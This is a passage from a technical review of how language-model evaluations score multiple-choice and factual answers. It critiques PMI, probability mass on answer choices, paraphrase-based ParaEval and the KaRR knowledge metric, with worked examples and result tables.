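Any list of paraphrases leaves some out. Holtzman and colleagues looked for a way to score answers that would handle surface form competition without a list. They proposed measuring how probable the question x is after the answer y, rather than how probable y is after x. The string being scored is then the same for every option, so an answer isn't penalized for rare wording, and two synonyms can both score highly.

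Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) × P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the same for every option, so ranking the options by P(x|y) is the same as ranking them by P(y|x) / P(y). The logarithm of that ratio is the PMI, and with a neutral lead-in d in place of an empty context it becomes domain conditional PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y|d)

They tested PMI on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. For every size, PMI was best or tied for best on more than half of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 47.2% to 58.4% on TREC, where the model identifies the type of answer a question calls for.

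PMI did badly on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a passage. The largest GPT-3 scored 57.6% with plain string probability, 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with the average log-likelihood per token. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many are odd whatever comes before them. PMI divides out how natural an ending is on its own, so it discards a useful clue. Holtzman and colleagues suspected a similar reason why PMI also did worse on the easy half of ARC, where the right answers include many stock phrases.

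They also suggested why averaging per token works at all. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens that are about equally common, so an answer with more tokens is usually a rarer string. Dividing by length may therefore crudely correct for rarity, which PMI does more directly.

### Testing whether competition is the cause

A gain from PMI doesn't prove that competition between synonyms was the problem. To check, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a test about causes and effects, because its sentences can be reversed. For example, "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" becomes "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", where the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", after each option.

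The flip worked as intended in this example. In the original direction, GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16, and that of "it was 3:30AM", an equally good answer, was about −20. If these are natural logs, the second wording was about 55 times less probable. After the flip, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 with either wording, and GPT-3 chose the right answer.

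Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition is the main reason plain probability scores lower, but their averages support this only weakly. Across the eight models, plain string probability scored 71.9% on the original COPA. Flipping the sentences, which removes the competition, added 0.7 points, while using PMI on the original sentences added 2.9. For the largest GPT-3, flipping lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, and PMI raised it to 89.2%. The researchers note that the flipped sentences are less natural. This may have hidden part of the benefit of flipping, but PMI must also be correcting something other than competition.

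Few tests can be flipped to put the answer before the question just by rearranging sentences. *Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models on reversed text, which let them compute the probability of a question given its answer directly. These models beat ordinary ones with the same training data on 4 of 11 tests. At 8 billion parameters, the reversed model's accuracy was 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary model, but only 49.2% on HellaSwag, compared with 71.6%. Reversed text was slightly harder to learn, which may explain some of the worse results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing competition between wordings can't by itself explain which tests the reversed models do better on.

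### What PMI corrects

An invented example separates the two problems. A model reads a hospital report about a patient with crushing chest pain and a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and has to name the diagnosis. The options are "flu", "panic attack" and "heart attack". Doctors would write "myocardial infarction", which means the same as "heart attack" here but isn't an option. Assume that the wrong options have no other wordings.

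| Complete answer | Probability after "Diagnosis:" alone | Probability after the report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flu" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| "panic attack" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| "heart attack" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 |
| "myocardial infarction" (not an option) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 27 |
| Both correct wordings | 0.04 | 0.60 | 15 |

By plain string probability, "flu" ranks first, at 0.12, because it is a common diagnosis that the model gives a high probability with or without the report. PMI corrects for this, since the ratio for "flu" is only 1.2, the lowest in the table. But the right option, "heart attack", still doesn't rank first. Its ratio is 3, compared with 5 for "panic attack", even though the two correct wordings together have a probability of 0.60 and a ratio of 15.

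The reason is that the report's clinical language changes how the probability divides between the two correct wordings. Let s be the listed wording's share of its class. For a listed wording a in the class A:

P(a|x) / P(a|d) = [P(A|x) / P(A|d)] × [s(x) / s(d)]

"Heart attack" has half of the class's probability after the neutral lead-in but only a tenth after the report, so its ratio is 3, a fifth of the class's ratio of 15. If its share had stayed at half, its ratio would also have been 15, and PMI would have picked the right answer. PMI therefore corrects for synonyms only to the extent that they take the same share of the class's probability with and without the question. It doesn't correct for the probability that the listed wording loses when the question makes a synonym more likely.

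PMI also introduces a bias against answers that are right for many questions. Suppose another patient does have flu, and the probability the model gives to "flu" rises from a baseline of 0.10 to 0.90. The ratio is 9, and it could never exceed 10 because a probability can't exceed 1. A rare disease that rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 20, so PMI ranks it above flu even though the model gives it a probability 450 times lower.

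### Measuring the lost probability

The bias against popular answers is one of several objections that Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) raised in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They also noted that nobody had measured surface form competition directly. Everyone had inferred it from accuracy, which can rise for other reasons. They defined the amount of competition as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options:

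competition = sum of [P(A|x) − P(a|x)] for every option a with class A

Computing this competition exactly would require a full list of synonyms, so they worked out an upper limit. They added up the probabilities of the listed options and called the total the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA. The model gives the remaining 1 − PMA to all other strings, so the competition can't be larger than that.

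The limit also shows when competition can't have changed the model's choice. This is the case if

1 − PMA < P(top option|x) − P(second option|x)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. In the hospital example, the options total 0.23 and the leader is ahead by 0.06, so the remaining 0.77 could easily change which option leads.

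Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to raise PMA by listing the options in the prompt, either as plain text or labelled with letters. When the options have letters, the model only has to produce a letter. They tested six models on three sets of questions, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. The table gives results with one solved example for CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%. OPT 30B and davinci, a GPT-3 model, are base models, and text-davinci-003 is an OpenAI model trained further to follow instructions.

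| Model | Prompt | PMA | Accuracy, plain probability | Accuracy, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Question only | 1.6% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| | Options as text | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.2% |
| | Options with letters | 97.3% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| davinci | Question only | 4.6% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| | Options as text | 85.6% | 51.3% | 29.2% |
| | Options with letters | 98.5% | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | Question only | 13.6% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
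| | Options as text | 93.0% | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| | Options with letters | 99.95% | 79.4% | 77.0% |

Listing the options in the prompt moved nearly all the probability onto them in every model, but only the instruction-trained model became more accurate. OPT 30B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, davinci's accuracy stayed within about three points across the three prompts. Over the same prompts, the share of questions on which competition between wordings could not have mattered rose from 3% to 88%.

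Most of the increase in PMA came from listing the options in the prompt and did not depend on knowing the answer. On MMLU, the models gave the options 67% of their probability on average when the prompt listed the options but left out the question. Adding the question raised PMA by only about 3 points, although it raised accuracy by about 12. A model can identify the acceptable strings from the list alone, and the question affects how it divides the probability among them.

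This may also be why summing over paraphrases improved accuracy so little. Jiang and colleagues listed the options in their prompts, and Wiegreffe and colleagues report that UnifiedQA writes out one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on OpenBookQA. If that holds for the other tests, other wordings had hardly any probability to add.

PMI nearly always helped when the prompt contained only the question, and usually hurt strong models when the prompt also listed the options. A likely reason is that a model can copy any listed option from the prompt, which makes even rare strings fairly probable. PMI then divides by each option's probability after the neutral lead-in, which is tiny for rare strings, so it favours the rarest option. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and lettered options without PMI for instruction-trained ones.

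### What is left of the diagnosis

These results refute the assumption that more probability on the options means better answers, but they don't show that competition is harmless. The lettered prompt presumably left OPT 30B's knowledge unchanged, but it also required matching an answer to a letter, and that added difficulty could outweigh any benefit from less competition. When PMA is 1.6%, much of the other 98.4% may have gone to wrong answers or to text that doesn't answer the question, rather than to synonyms. The harm from competition could be anywhere between zero and an upper limit too loose to be informative.

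Holtzman and colleagues were right that synonyms take probability from the listed answer. The claim that this is the main reason for low scores has much less support, and PMI's gains probably come more from correcting for common answers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes PMI's purpose as removing a bias towards options that are likely regardless of the question. It reports that scoring answer texts without listing the options works best for small base models, while lettered options become competitive as models grow.

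PMI is still used for some tests. The evaluation standard *OLMES* (2024) prescribes it for CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the harder half of ARC, and length normalisation or plain probability for the others. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to the same three. PMI does not reliably correct for differences in wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) compared two models trained on the same content in different languages, and found that PMI narrowed the gap between them on the easy half of ARC only from 5.3 to 4.4 points.

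## ParaEval and the scoring of each answer in its best wording

Most of the gap between the English and Spanish models that Janeiro and colleagues compared remained after PMI was applied. Their method, ParaEval, returns to listing synonyms. It gives each option in a multiple-choice question several wordings and scores the option by the most probable one.

### Same content, different wording

Comparing two models that know the same things helps to measure how much a test score depends on wording. Janeiro and colleagues tried to make such pairs by training one model on an English corpus and another on a Spanish translation of it, which they produced with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained the 1-billion-parameter (1B) models on 60 billion tokens, the 3B models on 80 billion, and the 8B models on 120 billion.

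Ordinary tokenisers split Spanish into more tokens than English, which lowers the log-likelihood of Spanish answers. Each language therefore got its own tokeniser, with about five characters per token in both. With a standard tokeniser and separate training texts, the 1B Spanish model scored 14.3 points below the English one on ARC-Easy. A Spanish tokeniser cut the gap to 11.8 points, and the translated corpus cut it to 5.9.

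Spanish might still be harder to model than English, so the researchers trained another 1B model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back. This model differs from the original English model only in the phrasing of its training text.

It is reasonable to assume that the paired models know the same things, but this may not be exactly true. Three language models rated 500 of the Spanish documents and gave average scores of 4.51 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.44 for completeness, so the Spanish models may have had slightly less to learn from.

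### How ParaEval scores a question

The procedure has five steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answers the question in its own words. If the answer is right, it becomes an extra wording of the correct option.
2. Claude paraphrases every option, with instructions to include a short form, a medium one and a longer one.
3. A program deletes duplicates, and also any new wording that matches a wording of a different option. Each option ends up with at most six wordings, including the original.
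4. The tester computes the log-likelihood of each wording after the question, and the option keeps the highest.
5. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

For an option with a set of wordings A, the score is

s(A) = the largest value of log P(a|q) for any a in A

One ARC-Easy question is about identifying a mineral. The 1B English model gave the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log-likelihood of −28.9, far below the −11.6 it gave "Weigh the mineral". It gave the correct option's paraphrase, "Streak test", −10.6, which was the highest score. If these are natural logs, the model found "Streak test" nearly 90 million times more probable than the original wording.

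ParaEval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In a question about what happens at depth, the model scored the correct answer, "They slow down" (−9.9), above "They speed up" (−12.5). With the paraphrases "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) and "Their speed increases" (−8.1), the wrong option scored slightly higher. The model's original correct answer apparently depended more on the wording than on any knowledge of the subject. Across ARC-Easy, the 1B English model gained 102 correct answers and lost 149, while the Spanish one gained 126 and lost 124.

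### Why the wrong options need paraphrases too

Janeiro and colleagues found that paraphrasing only the correct answers raised the 1B English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 72.3% to 79.9%, while paraphrasing only the distractors lowered it by about 12 points. The paper's list of contributions gives the gain from paraphrasing correct answers as 5 to 8 points, but the appendix shows a wider range. The gain was 5.7 points for the 1B model on HellaSwag, 14.4 for the 3B model on the harder half of ARC, and 29.2 for the 1B model on MMLU.

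The researchers conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing, and that the model knew the answers. The gain alone doesn't show this, because an option with six wordings has six chances to get the top score. Suppose a model knows nothing and every string gets a random score. If the correct option has six wordings and each of three distractors has one, six of the nine strings are correct, so the model scores 67%. If the correct option has one wording and each distractor has six, only one of the 19 strings is correct, so the model scores about 5%. If all four options have the same number of wordings, it scores 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

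Real paraphrases of an option tend to get similar scores, which weakens the effect, but the MMLU result still looks a lot like it. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.5% when only the correct option had paraphrases, but only to 34.0% when every option had them. Hardly any of the 29-point gain can therefore count as hidden knowledge.

A control class therefore needs as many wordings as the equivalence class, and they need to be equally good. ParaEval falls slightly short of this because it includes Claude's own answer only among the wordings of the correct option. That answer is a natural reply to the question, while the distractors' wordings are rewrites of a test author's phrases. This could inflate accuracy, although it should affect the English and Spanish models about equally.

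### What happened to the gaps

The table shows the 1B models' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with gaps in percentage points. Each model was tested in its own language.

| Test | English, standard | Spanish, standard | Gap | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 44.39 | 43.57 | 0.82 | 41.33 | 41.49 | −0.16 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.26 | 69.96 | 2.30 | 70.52 | 70.24 | 0.28 |
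| ARC, harder half | 38.62 | 37.49 | 1.14 | 39.79 | 39.76 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 33.54 | 30.87 | 2.68 | 34.41 | 33.92 | 0.49 |

For the 3B and 8B models, standard scoring gave gaps of up to 3.80 points, while ParaEval gave gaps of at most 0.52. The researchers trained these models only once per language, so it is hard to say how much of the smaller changes is due to chance. Even at 1B, the English score on the harder half of ARC had a standard deviation of 1.15 points between runs, about as large as the gap.

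Comparing the two English models gives cleaner evidence, since a difference between them can't be due to language. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on back-translated text was 2.3 points behind the other with standard scoring and 0.1 behind with ParaEval. On HellaSwag, it went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 ahead.

In one pair of 1B models, however, changing the prompt reduced the gap on ARC-Easy more than paraphrasing the answers did. The standard set-up puts the English words "Question:" and "Answer:" around Spanish questions and gives no solved examples, which produced a gap of 5.3 points. Spanish labels reduced it to 4.0, and five solved examples reduced it to 1.8. ParaEval then brought it to −0.3.

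This also weakens another of the paper's arguments. The 1B models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write out their answers, which Janeiro and colleagues take as a sign of equal knowledge. But that test used five solved examples in the model's own language, and the 5.3-point gap they compare these scores with came from the prompt without those examples.

The result also depends on using the plain log-likelihood. If the tester divides the log-likelihood by the length of the answer, ParaEval still leaves a gap of 2.5 points on ARC-Easy. Plain log-likelihood favours short strings, and Claude was told to write some short wordings. The researchers checked whether ParaEval simply picks the shortest option. In English it picked the shortest for 33.8% of questions, the same as standard scoring, and always picking the shortest would score only about 25%. ParaEval therefore doesn't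 just prefer short options, but the best wording of each option could still usually be a short one. In many of the paper's examples, it is much shorter than the original.

The choice of paraphraser matters on some tests, so the paper's claim that the method is "invariant to the paraphraser" is too strong. Paraphrases by GPT and Gemini models closed the gaps on MMLU about as well as Claude's did. But on HellaSwag, the 1B gap stayed at 0.8 points with Gemini's paraphrases. The 8B gap fell from 1.6 to 1.5 with Gemini's paraphrases, while Claude's reduced it to 0.5.

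For tests where the model writes its own answer, Janeiro and colleagues extended the list of accepted answers and improved the prompts at the same time. The 1B gap on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 2.22 to 0.03 points. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it fell only from 6.12 to 4.36. When three language models judged the replies instead, all the TriviaQA gaps were below 2 points, so the longer list must still have missed many right answers.

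### Larger models

The researchers also applied ParaEval to four existing open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The English–Spanish gap shrank in all 15 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points, but most of it usually remained. For Qwen2.5 72B, the gap fell from 7.3 to 4.1 points on MMLU, and for GPT-OSS 120B, it fell from 12.2 to 9.9 on the harder half of ARC. Using a larger pool of paraphrases from three language models helped, with Qwen's gap on the harder half of ARC falling from 4.4 to 1.9 points.

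Nobody had matched these models' English and Spanish training texts, so the models may really know more in English. A good measure should preserve the part of the gap that reflects this difference in knowledge. We don't know how large that part is, so we can't tell whether ParaEval removed too little of the gap or about the right amount.

### Rewording the question instead

Most research on sensitivity to wording has varied the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from well-known tests with typos, stray quotation marks, irrelevant additions and paraphrases. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

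Paraphrasing caused little of this damage. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful kind of word-level noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase of the question lowered it by 0.4. No open-weight model lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrasing, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. *Brittlebench* doesn't test ParaEval's claim directly, because it leaves the answer options unchanged and asks the model to reply with a letter. But its results fit the view that rewording matters most in the string whose probability the tester measures.

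*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support. It tested four open-weight models on the harder ARC questions in 12 prompt formats. When the options were scored by log-likelihood, the models' rankings under different formats had an average correlation of only 0.30. When the models wrote out answers and another language model marked them, the correlation was 0.92. Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts therefore came from the scoring. Some of it was real, since human markers found that only 52% of a sample of difficult science questions had the same result in all 12 formats.

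### Maximum, sum or average

Janeiro and colleagues take the maximum because they want to know whether the model knows the fact in at least one form. They argue that an average or a sum would measure whether the model gives high probability to every form.

This is right about the average of the log-likelihoods. If one wording has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001, the average is the same as for a single wording with a probability of about 0.005, so one awkward paraphrase can ruin a good answer. It is wrong about the sum, which is 0.3001. An improbable wording adds almost nothing to a sum, but it takes nothing away either. For n wordings,

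max log P ≤ log of the sum ≤ max log P + log n

With six wordings, the log of the sum can exceed the maximum by at most log 6, or about 1.79.

The researchers' own comparison shows how close the two are. The figures are the English–Spanish gaps in percentage points.

| Test and model size | Maximum | Sum | Average of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 0.28 | 0.58 | 4.84 |
| ARC, harder half, 3B | 0.51 | 1.37 | 5.97 |
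| ARC, harder half, 8B | 0.50 | 1.11 | 4.10 |
| HellaSwag, 1B | −0.16 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| HellaSwag, 3B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.24 |

On ARC, the maximum did slightly better than the sum, mostly in single training runs, but the sum gave the English models about 0.6 points more accuracy. Neither difference is large enough to show which method is better.

The maximum and the sum can favor different answers when one answer has many common wordings. Suppose the correct answer has four wordings with a probability of 0.12 each, and a wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.20. The maximum picks the wrong answer, although the model would give the right one 48% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An answer's wordings still split its probability, so taking the maximum doesn't fully remove surface form competition.

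ParaEval's formula leaves out the probability of stopping, so summing over wordings could count the same output twice. Taking the maximum avoids this, which is a practical argument for it, but without the stopping probability it can never select "New York City" over "New York". If the stopping probability is included, the sum better measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

### Paraphrases that carry different information

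Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) used paraphrases in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* to criticise a common way of comparing languages. Researchers often translate a text and treat the difference in log-likelihood as a sign of which language is harder to model. Poelman and de Lhoneux compared about 2,000 English news sentences with four human-written German versions of each. For 47% of the sentences, the English score fell between the German scores, so which language looked easier depended on which German version was used.

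Always taking the easiest German version made German look easier than English on average, and always taking the hardest made it look harder. Comparing the best of four German wordings with a single English wording is the same mistake as paraphrasing only the correct option.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects that there is no reason to expect paraphrases to be equally probable, because they carry different information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" could also be about whether there is a board or whether it would be socially acceptable to play.

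This objection doesn't count directly against ParaEval. The method takes the best wording on the assumption that the others will be less probable. It requires only that the wordings in a class be all right or all wrong as answers to the question.

Paraphrases that carry different information can fail to meet even this weaker condition, or change which fact the question tests. A model could have learned that a streak test identifies minerals without knowing that it involves dragging the mineral across a tile. One distractor in a genetics question was "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations". Its paraphrase, "Genes can skip generations", scored higher than the correct answer. The paraphrase resembles a popular saying about inherited traits, so the model may have been repeating a familiar phrase. The new wording is also arguably less clearly false than the old one.

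Janeiro and colleagues had two people check 20 random paraphrases in each language. They accepted all the Spanish ones and 19 of the English ones. In the one they rejected, the question asked for "two terms" and the paraphrase had turned the option into a clause. With one failure in 20, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The score also uses the most probable paraphrases rather than random ones, and a paraphrase may be more probable because it has become vaguer or closer to a stock phrase. Checking the wordings that changed a result would be more informative.

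### What a smaller gap proves

ParaEval still separates models that ought to differ. On the harder half of ARC, the English models score 39.8% at 1B, 48.3% at 3B and 56.7% at 8B, a slightly wider spread than with standard scoring. This matters because a score can close the gap between two models without measuring knowledge, since two models answering at random would both get 25%.

It is less certain that the correct gap is zero. The paired models were trained on the same content, but they may not have learned the same amount from it, and the Spanish tests are translations. If the Spanish models learned a little less, a method that erases the gap overcorrects, yet it would count as a success by the paper's standard. The reversal on HellaSwag may be an example of this, since it would be odd for a model to learn more from text that had been translated twice. A stricter experiment would remove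 certain facts from one model's training text, then check that its score falls only on those facts.

ParaEval also has no baseline that scores the options without the question, so an option may still get the highest score because it is a common phrase or because it sounds more like a correct answer than the distractors do.

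## KaRR and the comparison of an answer with chance

Changing the question and measuring how far the answer's probability falls gives a tester the baseline that ParaEval lacks. Qingxiu Dong, a researcher at Peking University, led two projects that use this idea. Contrastive knowledge assessment, from 2022, changes only the relation. KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), from 2023, changes the relation and the subject separately, and adds up the probabilities of many wordings.

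### Contrastive knowledge assessment

Tests like LAMA rank the candidate answers to a single question. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons to distrust such rankings, one of which is that a question can have several right answers but only one can rank first. In their example, a model's top answers to "Germany shares border with" were France, Russia and Austria. The model fails the question if the listed answer is the Czech Republic, which also borders Germany.

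The other reason is that a model ranks names highly when they often occur together, whatever the sentence says about them. One model ranked "Hindu" first both when asked which religion the Indian philosopher Adi Shankara was affiliated with and when asked which religion he was against.

Their alternative keeps the subject s and the object o, and compares the true relation r with false relations r′:

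CKA(s, r, o) = [P(o|s, r) + α] / [average of P(o|s, r′) + α]

For each relation, the researchers wrote by hand three false templates that contradict the true one but call for the same type of answer. For example, "[X] is the parent class of [Y]" is a false version of "[X] is the subclass of [Y]". They changed the relation rather than the object because there are far fewer relations than entities. The constant α keeps the ratio close to 1 when both probabilities are tiny.

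A score above 1 means the object is more probable with the true relation than with the false ones. The Czech Republic scored 4.45, so it passed despite its low rank, while "Hindu" ranked high but failed with a score of 0.98.

Dong and colleagues then tested two sizes of T5, a 2019 model from Google. Between 45% and 51% of the facts scored below 1, and they concluded that the models had stored nearly half of the facts incorrectly. This doesn't follow, because if a model ignored the relation and its probabilities varied at random with the wording, the true template would still beat the average of the false ones about half the time. T5's top answer was correct for only 0.6% to 2.5% of the facts, which also suggests that it mostly didn't know them, not that it had learned falsehoods.

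The score does respond to learning, though. When Dong and colleagues attached a small extra network to T5-base and trained it on 100 facts, the share of facts scoring below 1 fell from 48% to 17%, and the share that the model completed exactly rose from under 1% to 82%.

### Symbols and their aliases

Contrastive assessment uses one true wording per fact, so it can't show whether the model gets the fact right in other wordings. Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, gave "playwright" as William Shakespeare's job but "boatman" as the job of the "Swan of Avon", a nickname for Shakespeare. In *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) call such a model accurate but unreliable. They designed KaRR to measure reliability, which they define as producing the correct fact consistently across prompts with similar meanings.

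A language model assigns probabilities to strings such as "Shakespeare" and "Swan of Avon", not to Shakespeare the man. KaRR therefore treats the subject, relation and object as latent variables, which cannot be observed directly, and connects each to strings that the model can score. An alias represents the subject, a prompt such as "William Shakespeare worked as a" represents the subject and relation together, and an alias such as "playwright" or "dramatist" represents the object. The object's aliases together form the equivalence class.

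The probability of the object given the subject and the relation is then a double sum, over prompts b and over aliases a of the answer:

P(o|s, r) = sum over b of [P(b|s, r) × sum over a of P(a|b)]

The inner sum is the probability of the equivalence class after one prompt. The outer sum averages this over the prompts. The weight P(b|s, r) is the model's probability of writing that prompt, relative to the other prompts for the same fact.

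Here is the calculation with two prompts and invented numbers:

| Prompt | Weight | "playwright" | "dramatist" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "William Shakespeare worked as a" | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| "Swan of Avon worked as a" | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

P(o|s, r) is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28.

The weights work against the aim of measuring reliability. If the model had failed completely on the nickname, the result would have been 0.27 instead of 0.28. Models rarely write "Swan of Avon", so the prompt that exposed Alpaca's mistake gets little weight. Longer prompts also tend to get less weight, because every additional token lowers a string's probability.

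### The two ratios

In medicine, a risk ratio is the probability of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by its probability among people who weren't. KaRR applies the same calculation to prompts, with the mention of the relation or the subject as the exposure and the model producing the object as the outcome.

The first ratio compares the full prompt with prompts that name Shakespeare but don't ask about his occupation:

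KaRRᵣ = P(o|s, r) / P(o|s)

P(o|s) is an average over possible relations, so it covers prompts like "Shakespeare married a" and "Shakespeare defended a". Suppose "playwright" and its synonyms have an average probability of 0.007 after such prompts. The first ratio is then 0.28 / 0.007 = 40.

The second ratio compares the full prompt with prompts that ask about the occupation of other people:

KaRRₛ = P(o|s, r) / P(o|r)

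P(o|r) is an average over possible subjects. If the probability averages 0.028 after "Dante worked as a", "Thomas Edison worked as a" and so on, the second ratio is 0.28 / 0.028 = 10.

KaRR is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product:

KaRR = √(KaRRᵣ × KaRRₛ) = P(o|s, r) / √(P(o|s) × P(o|r))

In the example, this is √(40 × 10) = 20. Its logarithm is the average of two scores similar to pointwise mutual information, one with the relation unspecified and the other with the subject unspecified.

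A model that ignores the relation gets a KaRRᵣ of about 1, and one that ignores the subject gets a KaRRₛ of about 1. But KaRR is the geometric mean of the two ratios, so a very high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. If the subject makes no difference, but mentioning an occupation makes "playwright" 1,000 times more probable only because the prompt now calls for a profession, KaRR is √(1,000 × 1), or about 32. Taking the smaller of the two ratios would avoid this.

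### How KaRR estimates chance

The averages in the denominators should cover every relation and every subject, but that would require running the model on close to a million subjects for each fact. Dong and colleagues assume that all subjects are equally likely and that all relations are equally likely, and by default they sample only four alternatives for each average.

KaRR can depend heavily on which four alternatives are sampled. Suppose that the 0.028 in the example came from Dante at 0.060, Charles Dickens at 0.046, Edison at 0.004 and Abraham Lincoln at 0.002. If the sample had included Marie Curie at 0.002 instead of Dickens, the average would have been 0.017. KaRR would then have been about 26 instead of 20, even though the model would answer questions about Shakespeare in the same way. The researchers varied the sample size and found that scores from fewer than four alternatives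 correlated only weakly with human judgements. Larger samples gave higher correlations, so their default of four is the smallest size they considered reliable.

The assumption that all subjects and relations are equally likely may cause a bigger problem. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the model's probability of the answer by its probability of the prompt. To turn this into an average, the tester has to divide by the total probability of the prompts for that subject and relation. The assumption cancels out this division, but the prompts are not equally probable.

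Suppose the model gives prompts about Shakespeare 100 times the probability of those about each of the four other people, and gives "playwright" the same probability after every prompt. KaRRₛ should be 1, but the appendix formula gives 100. If the researchers' code follows the formula, KaRR is biased towards famous subjects for reasons unrelated to the answer.

### Data and threshold

KaRR covers all 600 English relations in T-REx, the collection that supplied LAMA's 41 relations. It uses at most 20 facts for each relation, 10,691 in total. This limit prevents a few common relations from dominating the result, since the 50 most frequent account for 90% of all the facts in the researchers' data.

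Dong and colleagues made the prompts from each relation's aliases in Wikidata. They added blanks for the subject and the object and had a language model correct the grammar. Two people then checked the results. This produced 3,488 templates, about six per relation.

The names also come from Wikidata, whose alias lists are short. The researchers collected 368,511 aliases for 207,985 objects, an average of fewer than two each. The 50 most frequent objects, which account for 40% of the facts, have about five each, while many others have one. For each model, the researchers left out aliases containing words outside its vocabulary. As in any comparison between prompts, the error from a missing alias only partly cancels. The formula has no factor for the probability of stopping, so an alias that begins with another alias counts twice.

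The researchers count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22. They chose this threshold so that the share of facts GPT2-XL is counted as knowing would match the share human raters credited it with knowing on a sample of 200 facts. A model's overall score is the percentage of facts above the threshold. In the Shakespeare example, the fact counts as unknown when the sample includes Dickens and as known when it includes Curie.

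The general level of the scores depends on the raters, because their judgments set the threshold. GPT2-XL knows 12.27% of the facts by this measure, but more lenient raters would have led to a lower threshold and a higher percentage. The researchers then applied the same threshold to every other model, although nobody had rated those models' answers.

### Comparison with human raters

The paper's main results table covers 20 models. One sentence in the experiments section still mentions 14, the number in the abstract of an earlier version, *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Generative Language Models* (2023). The tests of whether KaRR works used only GPT2-XL.

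For the human comparison, volunteers wrote prompts for 410 facts from LAMA's relations and revised each prompt until GPT2-XL completed it with the right type of answer. "The capital city of China is" didn't qualify, because the model continued it with phrases such as "home to". "The capital city of China is called" did, because the model continued that one with city names. The volunteers wrote 4,140 prompts, and three other people marked the model's answers as right or wrong. A fact's human score is the average of these marks.

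The researchers compared the human scores with KaRR and four other methods. LAMA@1 and LAMA@10 check whether the correct object is among the model's top one or top ten answers. ParaRel here is a score that requires answers to be correct and consistent across paraphrases. K-Prompts averages the probability of the answer over several prompts. It uses the same aliases and templates as KaRR but does not divide by chance.

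| Method | Correlation with human scores (Kendall's τ) | Share of unknown facts detected |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 0.17 | 83.25% |
| LAMA@10 | 0.08 | 65.81% |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 69.15% |
| K-Prompts | 0.32 | 78.00% |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 95.18% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of facts that two methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.43 means that KaRR and the raters agree on the order of about 72% of pairs, compared with about 59% for LAMA@1 and 50% by chance. Dong and colleagues call this correlation strong, which is generous, but it is clearly the highest of the five. The raters agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how well any method could match them.

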